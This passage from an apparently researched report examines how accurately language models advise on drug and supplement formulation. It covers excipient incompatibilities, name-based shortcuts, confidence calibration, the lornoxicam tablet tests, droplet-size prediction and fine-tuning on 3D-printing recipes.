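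Those scores suggest that the models have most of the textbook knowledge, but they don't show which wrong answers were guesses. The models did worst on questions with several correct options, where an answer with one missing or extra letter gets no credit. They averaged 69% on these, though the exam had only 40 of them. Choosing excipients is more like answering these questions than picking one letter out of five, because one bad ingredient can ruin a formulation.

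### What the formulation literature leaves out

Formulation adds difficulties of its own. Their separate effects on model errors are unknown, but the mechanisms are not hard to see.

Companies run compatibility screens for their own products and have little reason to publish the results. The public knows about the Maillard impurity in ADVANZ PHARMA's thyroid tablets because the company's employees wrote a paper defending a limit for it. Failed prototypes get even less space in the literature. A paper about a successful tablet may mention in one sentence that another filler made the tablets too soft, as the paper on Prussian blue tablets did with mannitol, but many papers probably omit this.

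Similar product names can also lead to errors. Kollidon 30 is povidone, a binder, and Kollidon CL is crospovidone, a disintegrant, so a two-character mistake can replace one with the other. Methocel K100 LV and Methocel K100M are both grades of HPMC, and much of the text a model learns from says only "HPMC" without giving the grade. But the viscosity of a standard solution differs about a thousandfold between the two, so a sustained-release formulation that works with K100M could release its drug far too quickly with K100 LV.

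Some recipes list two ingredients together without explaining why. Suppose forty companies each try lactose with a different amine drug. Ten keep their tablets dry enough to reach the market. The other thirty switch to another filler and never report what went wrong. The public record then has ten recipes that combine an amine with lactose and no reported failures. Someone who counted recipes would conclude that the combination always works, although it failed three times out of four.

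Successful recipes can also mislead. Two ingredients in the same tablet may sit in separate layers, or the product may depend on a special grade of an ingredient, a moisture-proof pack or a short shelf life. Two ingredients may even be mentioned together often because they are incompatible, as fluoxetine and lactose are.

A language model also processes the words around drug and excipient names, and it can learn the Maillard reaction from a chemistry textbook. But a frequent pairing can apparently outweigh other information. In a test described by HLTH (2026), a healthcare events company, several models attributed a patient's cough to the blood-pressure drug enalapril, which is known for causing coughs, even though the cough had started before the first dose. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the order of events but then contradicted itself, and some models advised stopping the drug. The physician who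 ran the test thought the mistake arose because many training texts pair this class of drugs with a dry cough. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one case and the cause was not measured. A similar formulation error would be recommending lactose because tablets usually contain it, even after the user has said that the drug is an amine.

### Names instead of structures

Formulators can often predict an incompatibility from a drug's structure, but language models may be relying on the drug's name. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, using models of the Llama and T5 families. Each question gave a drug's name and its SMILES string, a line of text that encodes how the atoms are connected. Performance fell by about 21% when the researchers replaced the name with "this molecule" or added a distracting drug name, but by only about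 5% when they removed the structure instead.

This is a serious weakness when formulating new drugs, the work that most needs help. A company's new drug may have only a code number, which no text in the training data connects with anything. The model then has to work from the drug's structure, which it barely used in these tests.

Li and colleagues also scored answers about molecules from 0 to 100, according to how well the scientific terms and wording matched a reference answer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 62, GPT-4o 56 and DeepSeek-R1 47. A fine-tuned T5 model with under a billion parameters scored 61. R1's low score may partly reflect its style, because correct answers in unfamiliar wording score lower. All of these models are old by now, and the name-masking experiment used smaller ones, so the best models of late 2026 may not depend on names to the same extent.

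Models err partly because they receive text as tokens, not letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. SMILES strings pose a similar problem. For example, the nitrogen that makes fluoxetine an amine is a single N in a string of about forty characters.

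The same remedy probably works for arithmetic errors. A model that writes out a sum, or passes it to a calculator, should rarely give a recipe that adds up to 0.24. These errors should therefore be declining faster than those that occur because the relevant data are unpublished.

### Can a false description help?

One result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had language models describe molecules from their SMILES strings. Most were wrong, but some predictions improved when the researchers added the descriptions to yes-or-no questions about the molecules, such as whether a compound blocks HIV or crosses from the blood into the brain.

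They tested seven models on five datasets. The measure was ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" molecule above a randomly chosen "no" molecule, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. These are averages over the five datasets for four of the models:

| Model | Structure only | With its best invented description | With facts from PubChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
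| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 57.5 | 64.1 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 53.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 55.3 | 56.1 |

The middle column gives the best result obtained with descriptions from Llama-3, the chemistry model ChemLLM or GPT-4o. PubChem is a public chemical database.

The gain of almost 16 points for Llama-3.1 is not very impressive, because its starting score of 41.7 is worse than chance. Reversing all its rankings would have given 58.3, slightly more than it scored with the invented descriptions. Every kind of invented description in the comparison lowered Llama-3's score. Facts from PubChem gave higher scores than the best of these descriptions in six of the seven models, with Falcon3-Mamba the exception.

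It is also unclear how much the falsehoods themselves contributed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a wrong description may act as a loose hypothesis that helps the model generalise, but extra chemical words could also just move an unstable model away from a bad default answer. The researchers measured hallucination against descriptions from another model, MolT5, which makes mistakes too. The experiment tested older models on screening drug candidates, so it does not show that a false statement about an excipient can improve a recipe, and it gives a formulator no way to tell a helpful falsehood from a dangerous one.

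### When the mistake is in the question

Some wrong advice starts with a false assumption in the user's question. "Which grade of lactose is best for a fluoxetine tablet?" assumes that at least one grade is suitable. A good answer would challenge that assumption, but answers to such questions usually name a grade, so a model may do the same. Abdulkarim and colleagues may have accidentally introduced a similar assumption when they permitted disintegrants in a sustained-release tablet.

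*Multi model assurance analysis* tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases that physicians had validated, each with one deliberately invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. A model given such a detail can repeat it or build on it. A formulator who types the wrong solubility or names the wrong salt of a drug also gives the model a false detail, but does so by accident, when nobody is looking for the error.

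### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning?

In medicine, faulty reasoning appears to cause more wrong answers than missing knowledge does, so better data alone may not prevent most of them. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Physicians who examined the remaining errors traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to gaps in knowledge.

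Asking the models to write out their reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. With such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to over 97%. MedGemma, a medical model, stayed between 28.6% and 61.9%. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of medical training itself, because the two groups of models differed in much more than their training texts.

The point about reasoning probably applies to formulation too. To identify the problem with combining fluoxetine hydrochloride, lactose and magnesium stearate, a model has to connect facts about the drug's salt form, the alkaline lubricant and the sugar. It could answer a question about each fact correctly and still recommend combining all three ingredients. Time also matters, because a blend that looks fine on the first day may fail after six months.

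The percentages from medicine don't carry over to formulation, and they vary even within medicine. Lu, Liu and colleagues, in *MHB*, found hallucination rates between 29.1% and 59.0% among leading models on realistic patient conversations and complex case reports. Doctors also publish a great deal about common drugs and diseases, whereas companies keep many compatibility results private. Gaps in knowledge could easily account for a larger share of the errors in formulation than in medicine, because a model can't use reasoning to replace a missing measurement, such as the peroxide content of an untested excipient lot.

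### Does stated confidence mean anything?

Users could tolerate many of these errors if a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so that answers marked "90% sure" were right nine times out of ten. Such a model is called well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but clearly less so after the training that made it an assistant. The chart shows the model's internal probabilities, which differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

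Direct evidence for formulation is lacking. The 2026 measurements use general questions, and none compares a chatbot's stated confidence with laboratory results on excipients. The closest thing to a chemistry test is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert questions from dozens of fields, including chemistry. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, most models had calibration errors above 70%. That figure is out of date because models have since become far more accurate on the exam.

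The newest general test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), asked 15 frontier models how sure they were of their answers. It used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while one given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline equivalent to guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. Choosing the model with the highest test accuracy therefore does not guarantee that its stated confidence is reliable.

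*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates. For a formulator, this means that a model's stated confidence is least reliable for unusual drugs, where advice would be most valuable.

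According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models assigned more confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's. Overall, confidence looked much the same for right and wrong answers.

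Small models are especially bad at judging how likely they are to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply to give their confidence as a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The Llama 2 model that Okubena and colleagues trained on printing recipes is in that size range. An assurance from a model this small is therefore almost no evidence that a filament will print.

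A language model often holds a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the confidence it expresses. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that one pattern in the numbers a model computes as it answers tracked quite well whether the answer was likely to be right, while a nearly unrelated pattern governed the confidence the model expressed. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the inflated confidence in two models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by adjusting them. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a formulator who uses ChatGPT or Claude through a website doesn't have.

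## How did the formulations and predictions of general-purpose models do in tests?

General-purpose models have proposed tablets that a laboratory could make and that released their drug slowly, but most did not match the product they were meant to imitate. The models' numerical predictions were worse than their recipes. The best evidence on recipes is the lornoxicam study of July 2026, in which researchers made every tablet that two chatbots proposed. A benchmark on self-emulsifying mixtures tested predictions for far more formulations but involved no new laboratory work.

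### Six lornoxicam tablets

Abdulkarim and colleagues sent the same prompt once to GPT-4o and once to DeepSeek-R1 and kept the first complete answer from each. The prompt asked for three tablet recipes that imitate Lorox OD, a marketed sustained-release tablet with 16 mg of lornoxicam. The models could choose from 17 excipients that the laboratory had in stock. The researchers did not correct, replace or leave out any of the recipes. The ingredients in all six add up exactly to the intended tablet weight, which is 430 mg for GPT-4o's recipes and 400 mg for DeepSeek-R1's.

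For each recipe, the researchers mixed the powder, pressed a batch of 200 tablets and stirred six of them for 24 hours in a liquid about as acidic as the contents of the small intestine. They also measured the tablets' drug content and friability, the share of weight they lose when tumbled in a rotating drum. To pass, a tablet needed a similarity factor (f2) of at least 50, a friability of no more than 1%, and between 95% and 105% of the stated dose.

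| Tablet | Polymers that slow release | f2 | Typical gap from Lorox OD (points) | Friability (%) | Drug content (% of stated dose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 1 | 37.2% HPMC K100M | 28.61 | 26.8 | 0.225 | 95.3 |
| ChatGPT 2 | 23.3% HPMC K4M, 14.0% HPMC E4M CR | 49.70 | 10.1 | 0.000 | 95.7 |
| ChatGPT 3 | 23.3% HPMC E4M, 9.3% Carbopol | 71.31 | 3.6 | 1.108 | 103.0 |
| DeepSeek 1 | 12.5% HPMC K100M, 5.0% HPMC K4M | 48.06 | 10.9 | 0.000 | 97.0 |
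| DeepSeek 2 | 10.0% HPMC E4M CR, 7.5% Carbopol | 49.16 | 10.3 | 0.247 | 119.4 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 17.5% HPMC K100M | 31.98 | 22.9 | 0.249 | 116.6 |

None of the six passed all three tests. Only ChatGPT's third tablet released its drug like Lorox OD, but it was slightly too crumbly.

The recipes help explain the differences. ChatGPT's first tablet was more than a third HPMC K100M, a very viscous grade, and released less than half of its drug in 24 hours, while Lorox OD released about 85% in 12. The successful tablet used less HPMC, of a much less viscous grade. It also contained Carbopol, another gel-forming polymer, and dicalcium phosphate, a filler that barely dissolves. Abdulkarim and colleagues think the Carbopol thickened the gel while the filler kept the tablet rigid.

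### How close is close enough?

Regulators use f2 to judge whether two products release a drug in much the same way. The formula is

f2 = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + D)),

where D is the average squared gap between the two release curves. Each gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the amounts the two products have released at the same time. Two identical curves have a D of 0 and an f2 of 100. If the curves are 10 points apart at every time, D is 100, the square root of 101 is about 10.05, and f2 comes to 49.9. The pass mark of 50 therefore allows a typical gap of just under 10 points. The gaps in the table come from running this calculation backwards.

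Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so one 20-point miss adds as much to D as four 10-point misses. Many late measurements would also raise the score, because once both products have released nearly all of their drug, their curves lie close together even if they differed earlier. Regulators therefore allow only one measurement after 85% release, and Abdulkarim and colleagues followed that rule.

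Three of the five failures were close to the pass mark, and ChatGPT's second tablet missed it by 0.3. These three look worse on a second measure, f1, which adds up the gaps between the two curves and expresses the sum as a percentage of the total for the reference product. They scored between 24 and 28, above the limit of 15, while the successful tablet scored 9.66. Both measures compare curves from a laboratory vessel, and Abdulkarim and colleagues did not claim from them that any tablet would act like Lorox OD in a patient.

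### Why the forecasts looked better than they were

Each model also predicted how much drug its tablets would have released at ten time points. The correlation between the predicted and measured curves was very high, from 0.95 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between them, was between 17.9 and 25.7 percentage points.

Both results can be true because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a tablet has released 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its drug at five successive times, and a model predicts 30%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Every prediction is 20 percentage points too high, so the RMSE is 20 points, but the correlation is exactly 1. The average percentage error is 82%, mostly because the first prediction is three times the measured value.

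A high correlation is also easy to get here because the total amount released can only rise. Abdulkarim and colleagues fitted a straight line to each tablet's release over time, and the quality of those fits implies a correlation of about 0.96 to 0.99 between release and elapsed time. The models' forecasts correlated no more strongly with measured release than elapsed time did. The researchers warn against treating the forecasts' correlations as evidence of accurate prediction.

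The prompt included release data for Lorox OD, so a model could have made a forecast without any skill by repeating those figures for every tablet. This would have been more accurate than the models' own forecasts for four of the six tablets, often by a wide margin. For DeepSeek's second tablet, for example, the error would have been about 10 points instead of 25.7. These estimates come from the gaps in the table and are approximate because f2 may leave out a late measurement that RMSE includes, but one measurement could not account for differences this large.

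The successful tablet ChatGPT designed stayed within about 4 points of its target, Lorox OD, but ChatGPT's forecast for that tablet was off by 24.3 points. The forecast must therefore have been roughly 20 points away from Lorox OD as well, so ChatGPT did not predict the match.

Part of the error may come from the prompt, which specified release over 12 hours. Lorox OD released its drug for longer than that, and five of the six forecasts were too high on average, especially at later times. The forecast for ChatGPT's first tablet, the slowest of all, was slightly too low. ChatGPT could apparently predict that so much K100M would slow release a great deal, but not reliably by how much.

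### A bad recipe or a bad batch?

A recipe's test results also depend on the people and machines that make the tablets. In the friability test that ChatGPT's third recipe failed, ten tablets weighed 4.51 grams before tumbling and 4.46 grams afterwards. If they had lost 0.04 grams instead of 0.05, the loss would have been 0.89%, and they would have passed. These were also the softest tablets in the study, and the researchers set the compression force separately for each recipe. Pressing harder might have solved the problem, although it might also have changed the release curve.

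The drug content of DeepSeek's second and third tablets is a more serious failure, because a patient would have received up to 19% too much lornoxicam. The extra drug must have come from how the laboratory weighed, mixed or measured the powder, not from the recipes. DeepSeek's recipes all specify 16 mg of lornoxicam in a 400 mg tablet, and the finished tablets had almost exactly the right weight. The first tablet, with a very similar composition, contained 97% of the dose.

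Abdulkarim and colleagues suspect segregation, in which drug and filler particles separate after mixing, a common problem when the drug makes up only 4% of the powder. Segregation moves drug around within a batch without adding any, so if some tablets contained too much, others should have contained too little. But the six tablets of DeepSeek's second formulation used in the release test also gave about 119%. A weighing error is at least as plausible there, since an extra 0.6 grams of lornoxicam in the batch could explain the excess. The results for the third formulation fit segregation better, because its tablets contained 116.6% of the dose in one test and released only about 98% in the other.

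The disintegrants, which work against sustained release, clearly came from the models. All three ChatGPT tablets contained one, as did DeepSeek's third tablet, at 1%. One of these four tablets was the best match to Lorox OD. Nobody made the same tablets without the disintegrant, so it is unknown whether it harmed or even helped the result.

### What one success in six can show

The study's design made some kinds of error nearly impossible. The models worked from a fixed list of 17 real excipients, so they had little opportunity to invent an ingredient. The list also included each excipient's role and, for the HPMC grades, a note that higher viscosity means slower release. A model that followed the list would probably have produced a tablet that released its drug slowly. Matching a particular release curve was harder, and one tablet did so.

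Abdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models with other methods, so it is unclear whether one in six is a good result. They call for a comparison with random, expert-designed and statistically optimised recipes. If one in six random recipes, with polymers and amounts drawn from the same list and within the same limits, also matched Lorox OD, the models would have done no better than random selection. An experienced formulator might have matched it on the first attempt or only on the tenth.

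Six tablets is also a very small sample. If each recipe had the same independent chance of success, one success in six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. ChatGPT's one match and DeepSeek's none therefore provide almost no evidence about which model is better. Each model answered only once, so a second request might have produced three quite different tablets.

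*AI-Driven Simulation and Design of Sustained Release Metformin Tablets* reported a somewhat better result from an earlier test with GPT-4. This is apparently the metformin work that Abdulkarim and colleagues say they built on. Researchers again limited the model to chosen ingredients and then made the tablets. Two of them scored above 75 on f2, meaning their drug release typically differed from the marketed product's by less than 3 percentage points. The others released metformin too slowly or too quickly. Metformin is one of the most widely used diabetes drugs, and many companies sell sustained-release versions, so GPT-4's training data probably included far more relevant recipes than GPT-4o's did for lornoxicam.

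### Predicting droplet size

Craig and colleagues tested predictions on a much larger scale. They all work for Intrepid Labs, a Toronto company that uses AI to develop drug formulations and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They used the public collection of 668 self-emulsifying formulations of 20 drugs and asked the models to predict droplet size, the percentage of drug in the mixture, and the polydispersity index, which measures how much the droplets vary in size.

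They turned each formulation into a "formulation card", a block of text listing the drug's structure and properties, the name and percentage of every other ingredient, and totals for the oils, surfactants and co-solvents. The prompt contained 0, 5, 10 or 20 cards with their answers, followed by one card without answers. The model had to reply with a code from 0 to 999 for each number and a short reason. If it was uncertain, it had to give its best single estimate, so it could not decline to answer.

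The test had two versions. In one, the example cards described other mixtures of the same drug, as if a company had already made a first batch of prototypes. In the other, all the examples came from different drugs, as if work on a new drug had just begun. Craig and colleagues compared the language models with three conventional methods, each trained on 20 examples. Ridge regression and linear support vector regression both fit a weighted sum of the numbers on the card, and a random forest averages the results of many decision trees.

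The table shows how well each method ranked the formulations when given 20 examples. The values are rank correlations, so 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it.

| Method | Droplet size, known drug | Droplet size, new drug | Drug content, known drug | Drug content, new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 | −0.03 |
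| GPT-5-mini | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Linear support vector regression | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

For a known drug, the best language models were useful but no better than much simpler methods. Claude Sonnet 4's rank correlation for droplet size rose from 0.13 with no examples to 0.23 with five, 0.41 with ten and 0.52 with twenty. At 0.52, it would pick the mixture with the larger droplets in roughly two out of three pairs, compared with one in two by guessing.

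Even with 20 examples, the droplet sizes predicted by GPT-5 and Claude were off by just under 100 nanometres on average, a large error for droplets that are often no more than a few hundred nanometres across. Averaged over the drugs, every language model and every conventional method did worse than simply predicting the average size of a drug's mixtures for each of them. A formulator could use such predictions to decide which prototypes to make first, but would still need to measure them.

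For a new drug, no method could rank the mixtures by droplet size. This matters more than the results for drugs that already have measurements, because a company that has measured 20 mixtures of its drug can run a ridge regression on an ordinary computer instead. The one apparent exception to the poor results for new drugs is Claude's 0.52 for drug content. Craig and colleagues suggest that a language model can apply general knowledge of chemistry from one drug to another.

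A simpler explanation may be that Claude partly relied on subtraction. The percentages in each record add up to 100, and the card lists everything except the drug. On the paper's sample card, for a cannabidiol mixture, the other ingredients total 94.58%, so the drug must make up the remaining 5.42%. If the other cards work the same way, anyone can calculate the drug content without knowing any chemistry. No model did so reliably, since the lowest average error in any version of the test was 1.5 percentage points.

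The answer codes also distort the results. A code of 0 stood for the lowest value in the training data and 999 for the highest, but the prompt did not give those two values, so without examples a code of 500 could mean 100 nanometres or several thousand. With twenty examples instead of none, Claude's average error for new drugs fell from 1,842 to 701 nanometres, and GPT-4.1's fell from 2,023 to 154. Their rank correlations stayed below 0.2 throughout, so the models had mostly learned the scale from the examples, and very little about what makes droplets large or small.

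Some of the scores are probably noise. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model overall, had a rank correlation of 0.52 for the polydispersity index of new drugs when given five examples, but 0.03 with ten and −0.19 with twenty.

More reasoning had mixed effects. With ten examples of a known drug, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high cut its average error for droplet size from 123 to 111 nanometres, but its rank correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.39. The models' written reasons can sound convincing even when their predictions are weak. When models were given no examples, the best rank correlation for droplet size was 0.26, but one model's explanation for a cannabidiol mixture still cited the drug's affinity for fat, the balance of the surfactants and the lack of a co-solvent, which are the factors a formulator would consider.

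### A face mask and a food supplement

Two studies of products that are not medicines show errors that a fixed list or a numerical test would miss. They are only indirect evidence for pharmaceutical formulation.

In *Utilizing a Large Language Model for Training Students*, Bilbao, West and colleagues (2025) had ten students improve a cosmetic face mask with advice from ChatGPT 3.5. The students made about 19 versions, and the researchers considered the product fit to sell after two. ChatGPT was good at naming substitutes, such as guar gum for xanthan gum, both of which thicken water, but bad at giving amounts. One prompt gave the full recipe, with 0.6% xanthan gum in a 50-gram batch, or 0.3 grams, and asked for the right mass of a substitute. ChatGPT started from 5 grams instead, worked through algebra that ended in "Mass of Guar Gum = Mass of Guar Gum", and recommended 5 grams, about 17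 times as much gum as the recipe had.

In another exchange, the students introduced the error. They asked ChatGPT for a new preservative in a recipe whose percentages added up to 100.8. It suggested 1% phenoxyethanol, a common and sensible choice, to replace the old preservative's 0.9%. It left everything else unchanged, which raised the total to 100.9%, and did not mention that the total exceeded 100%. The students eventually wrote their own program to convert recipes into grams. Bilbao and colleagues also noticed that some mistakes took expertise to spot, which is a problem for a tool meant for beginners.

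In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Food Supplement Development*, Háber, Szabó and Figler (2026) tested much newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each model to design a supplement for people with prediabetes, using a "deep research" function that searches the web and writes a report with references. They ran the prompt once per model, scored the answers themselves and did not make any of the products.

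Invented references had almost disappeared. The researchers could verify all but one of the 126 citations in the six reports. Web search is probably much of the reason, since a model that has just opened an article rarely has to recall its title. However, some of the real references had little to do with the product.

The remaining errors mostly concerned dose limits and legal status. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each proposed 400 micrograms of chromium a day, above the European limit of 250 that Háber and colleagues cite. Five of the six models included berberine, a plant compound that some EU countries, including Hungary, advise against or prohibit in supplements. Claude and Perplexity added banaba leaf extract, which cannot be sold in the EU without prior authorisation. Only ChatGPT avoided all three problems.

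Gemini's recipe also calls for capsules that nobody could make, although every ingredient is real and each amount looks reasonable by itself. It divides the daily dose between two capsules, each with 500 mg of berberine, 250 mg of cinnamon extract and 175 mg of magnesium in the form of magnesium bisglycinate. Pure magnesium bisglycinate is only about 14% magnesium, so 175 mg of magnesium requires about 1,240 mg of the compound, and each capsule would have to hold about 2 grams of powder. The largest standard capsule has a volume of about 1.4 millilitres, enough for little more than a gram of most powders. Claude and Perplexity offered a powdered drink as an alternative because their ingredients were too bulky for capsules, and ChatGPT chose a powder from the start.

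The overall scores matter less than these errors. Claude and Perplexity came first with 33 points out of 40, ChatGPT got 32, and Gemini came last with 12. But two of the eight criteria rewarded length and the number of references, and without them ChatGPT would have come first. Three of the totals, including ChatGPT's, are also one point higher than the sum of the individual criterion scores.

### How old were the models?

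Most of these results come from models well behind the best of late 2026. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 came out between January and August 2025. The lornoxicam study appeared in July 2026, but GPT-4o was more than a year old when the researchers began using it in October 2025, and GPT-5 was available by then. The supplement study tested the newest models among these studies, but newer ones have since superseded even those. None of the tests involved a model with extra training on recipes, like that of Okubena and colleagues, or an agent connected to a laboratory.

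Newer models have probably overcome some of these weaknesses. GPT-3.5 could not scale a recipe to 50 grams, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 produced six recipes that added up exactly. Current models can also write and run a short program that compares a list of doses with a table of limits.

Progress on forecasting release or droplet size is harder to infer. A current model could simulate a swelling tablet instead of guessing its release curve, but the simulation would still need measurements of the drug and the specific polymer grade. General-purpose models have become better at design in other areas. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, with some help from specialised models, showed evidence of binding across five targets in laboratory tests.

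## Do specialised training, retrieval and laboratory data make the advice reliable?

Specialised training, retrieval and laboratory data each remove some kinds of error and leave others. Fine-tuning can stop a large enough model from inventing ingredients and teach it to give percentages that add up to 100. Databases and calculators replace guessed properties with measured or computed ones. Laboratory feedback improves whatever the laboratory measures, which so far has mostly been solubility. None of these methods yet does much to prevent errors about slow reactions between a drug and an excipient, such as the one between lactose and amines, because the data behind these systems include very little on what happens during storage.

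### Fine-tuning on printing recipes

In January 2026, Okubena and colleagues published the most direct test of fine-tuning. They used more than 1,400 recipes, a third of them with paracetamol, for a printer that melts a drug-loaded plastic filament and deposits it in layers. An earlier project had collected the recipes to train conventional models. Okubena and colleagues rewrote each record as a question giving the drug and its percentage, and an answer giving the excipients, the printability and a description of the filament (good, flexible, brittle, unextrudable or unknown).

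The researchers trained four freely downloadable models. Llama 2 and Mistral have about 7 billion parameters each, T5-XL has about 3 billion, and BioGPT has 350 million. The researchers expected BioGPT to have an advantage because its developers had trained it on abstracts of biomedical papers.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction to the model's original parameters. Llama 2 stores many of its parameters in square tables with 4,096 rows and columns, or almost 17 million numbers each. The correction to such a table is the product of two narrow tables. The researchers trained 8,388,608 parameters, which implies narrow tables of 4,096 by 16, so each correction needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 17 million. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* lists this method among the remedies for overfitting, in which a model with little data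 memorises its examples instead of learning from them.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, greatly affected the answers. At 0.01 the models mostly produced gibberish. At 0.000001 the answers were also poor, perhaps because four passes through the data were too few for such small steps. At 0.0001, Llama 2 and T5-XL named real excipients in sensible combinations, typically a main polymer, a plasticiser and a lubricant, with percentages that added up to 100.

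Mistral's recipe that added up to 0.24 came from the lowest learning rate, so it probably reflects the original model more than the new data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Mistral's answer to the same request listed five real excipients that, with the paracetamol, totalled exactly 100%. But 15% of the mixture was the preservative methylparaben, and the answer described the filament as brittle but the formulation as directly printable.

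BioGPT did badly at every rate. For amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, it produced an ingredient name beginning "PolyhydroxyethylcelluloseKluctratekkate", apparently a garbled form of Klucel, a brand of hydroxypropyl cellulose. Training more parts of the model produced mostly real ingredient names, but three of the resulting recipes totalled only 40%, 70% and 75%, including the drug. One of them listed magnesium stearate twice, at 10% each time.

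Okubena and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They reason that names like Eudragit and Klucel are rare in ordinary text, so learning them may have impaired the model's general ability to use language, and that smaller models are more vulnerable to this. Their explanation remains a hypothesis because the paper does not compare BioGPT's general writing before and after the training, which would be the obvious test.

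Another possible explanation is that BioGPT didn't learn where to stop, since much of the garbled text comes after a complete answer that ends with the sentence about the filament. Its final training loss, a measure of error on the training data, was 2.9, compared with 0.13 for Llama 2, so it may also have learned too little.

The paper concludes that a model's architecture matters more than biomedical training. The comparison can't cleanly separate the two effects, because Llama 2 also has twenty times as many parameters as BioGPT. But the result is consistent with the weak performance of specialised medical models on hallucination tests, and it is a good reason not to choose a model just because it is labelled biomedical.

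### Scores that miss a bad recipe

Okubena and colleagues first graded the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two families of scores from 0 to 1 for how closely a text matches a reference text. BLEU counts runs of one to four words that appear in both, while ROUGE-1 counts single words. At the best learning rate, the results were:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| T5-XL | 0.53 | 0.70 |
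| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| BioGPT | 0.24 | 0.47 |

These scores mostly measure whether the phrasing is right. One reference answer for 5% paracetamol lists 40% guar gum, 40% shellac, 10% methylparaben and 5% polyethylene glycol, between two stock phrases. If a model swapped the figures for shellac and methylparaben, the mixture would be 40% preservative, but the answer would still get a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1 because it would contain the same words. A model that got every ingredient and amount wrong but kept the stock phrases and units would still score about 0.65, compared with T5-XL's average of 0.70.

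Good recipes can also score poorly. The data contain another answer to the same request, based on guar gum and polycaprolactone, so a model that repeats one recipe word for word gets a low score if the software compares it with the other.

The researchers noticed that these scores did not reflect the quality of the recipes, so they designed their own score, called VELVET, where lower is better. The software removes the stock phrases from an answer and splits the rest into ingredients. Each ingredient is a point in a space built from the formulation data, where ingredients that often occur together lie close together. An ingredient missing from the data gets the largest distance found there, 9.4475.

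The paper describes the next step, calculating a score, in two different ways. In the methods, the score is the average distance between each suggested ingredient and each ingredient of the reference recipe, which would measure agreement with one known recipe. In a diagram caption, it is the average distance between the drug and the suggested excipients, which would measure how usual those excipients are for that drug.

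The version in the methods can give the same score to a complete recipe and one that leaves out half of the ingredients. Suppose the reference recipe has two ingredients, A and B, which are 6 units apart. If a model's recipe contains both, the distances are 0, 6, 6 and 0, which average 3. If it contains only A, the distances are 0 and 6, which also average 3.

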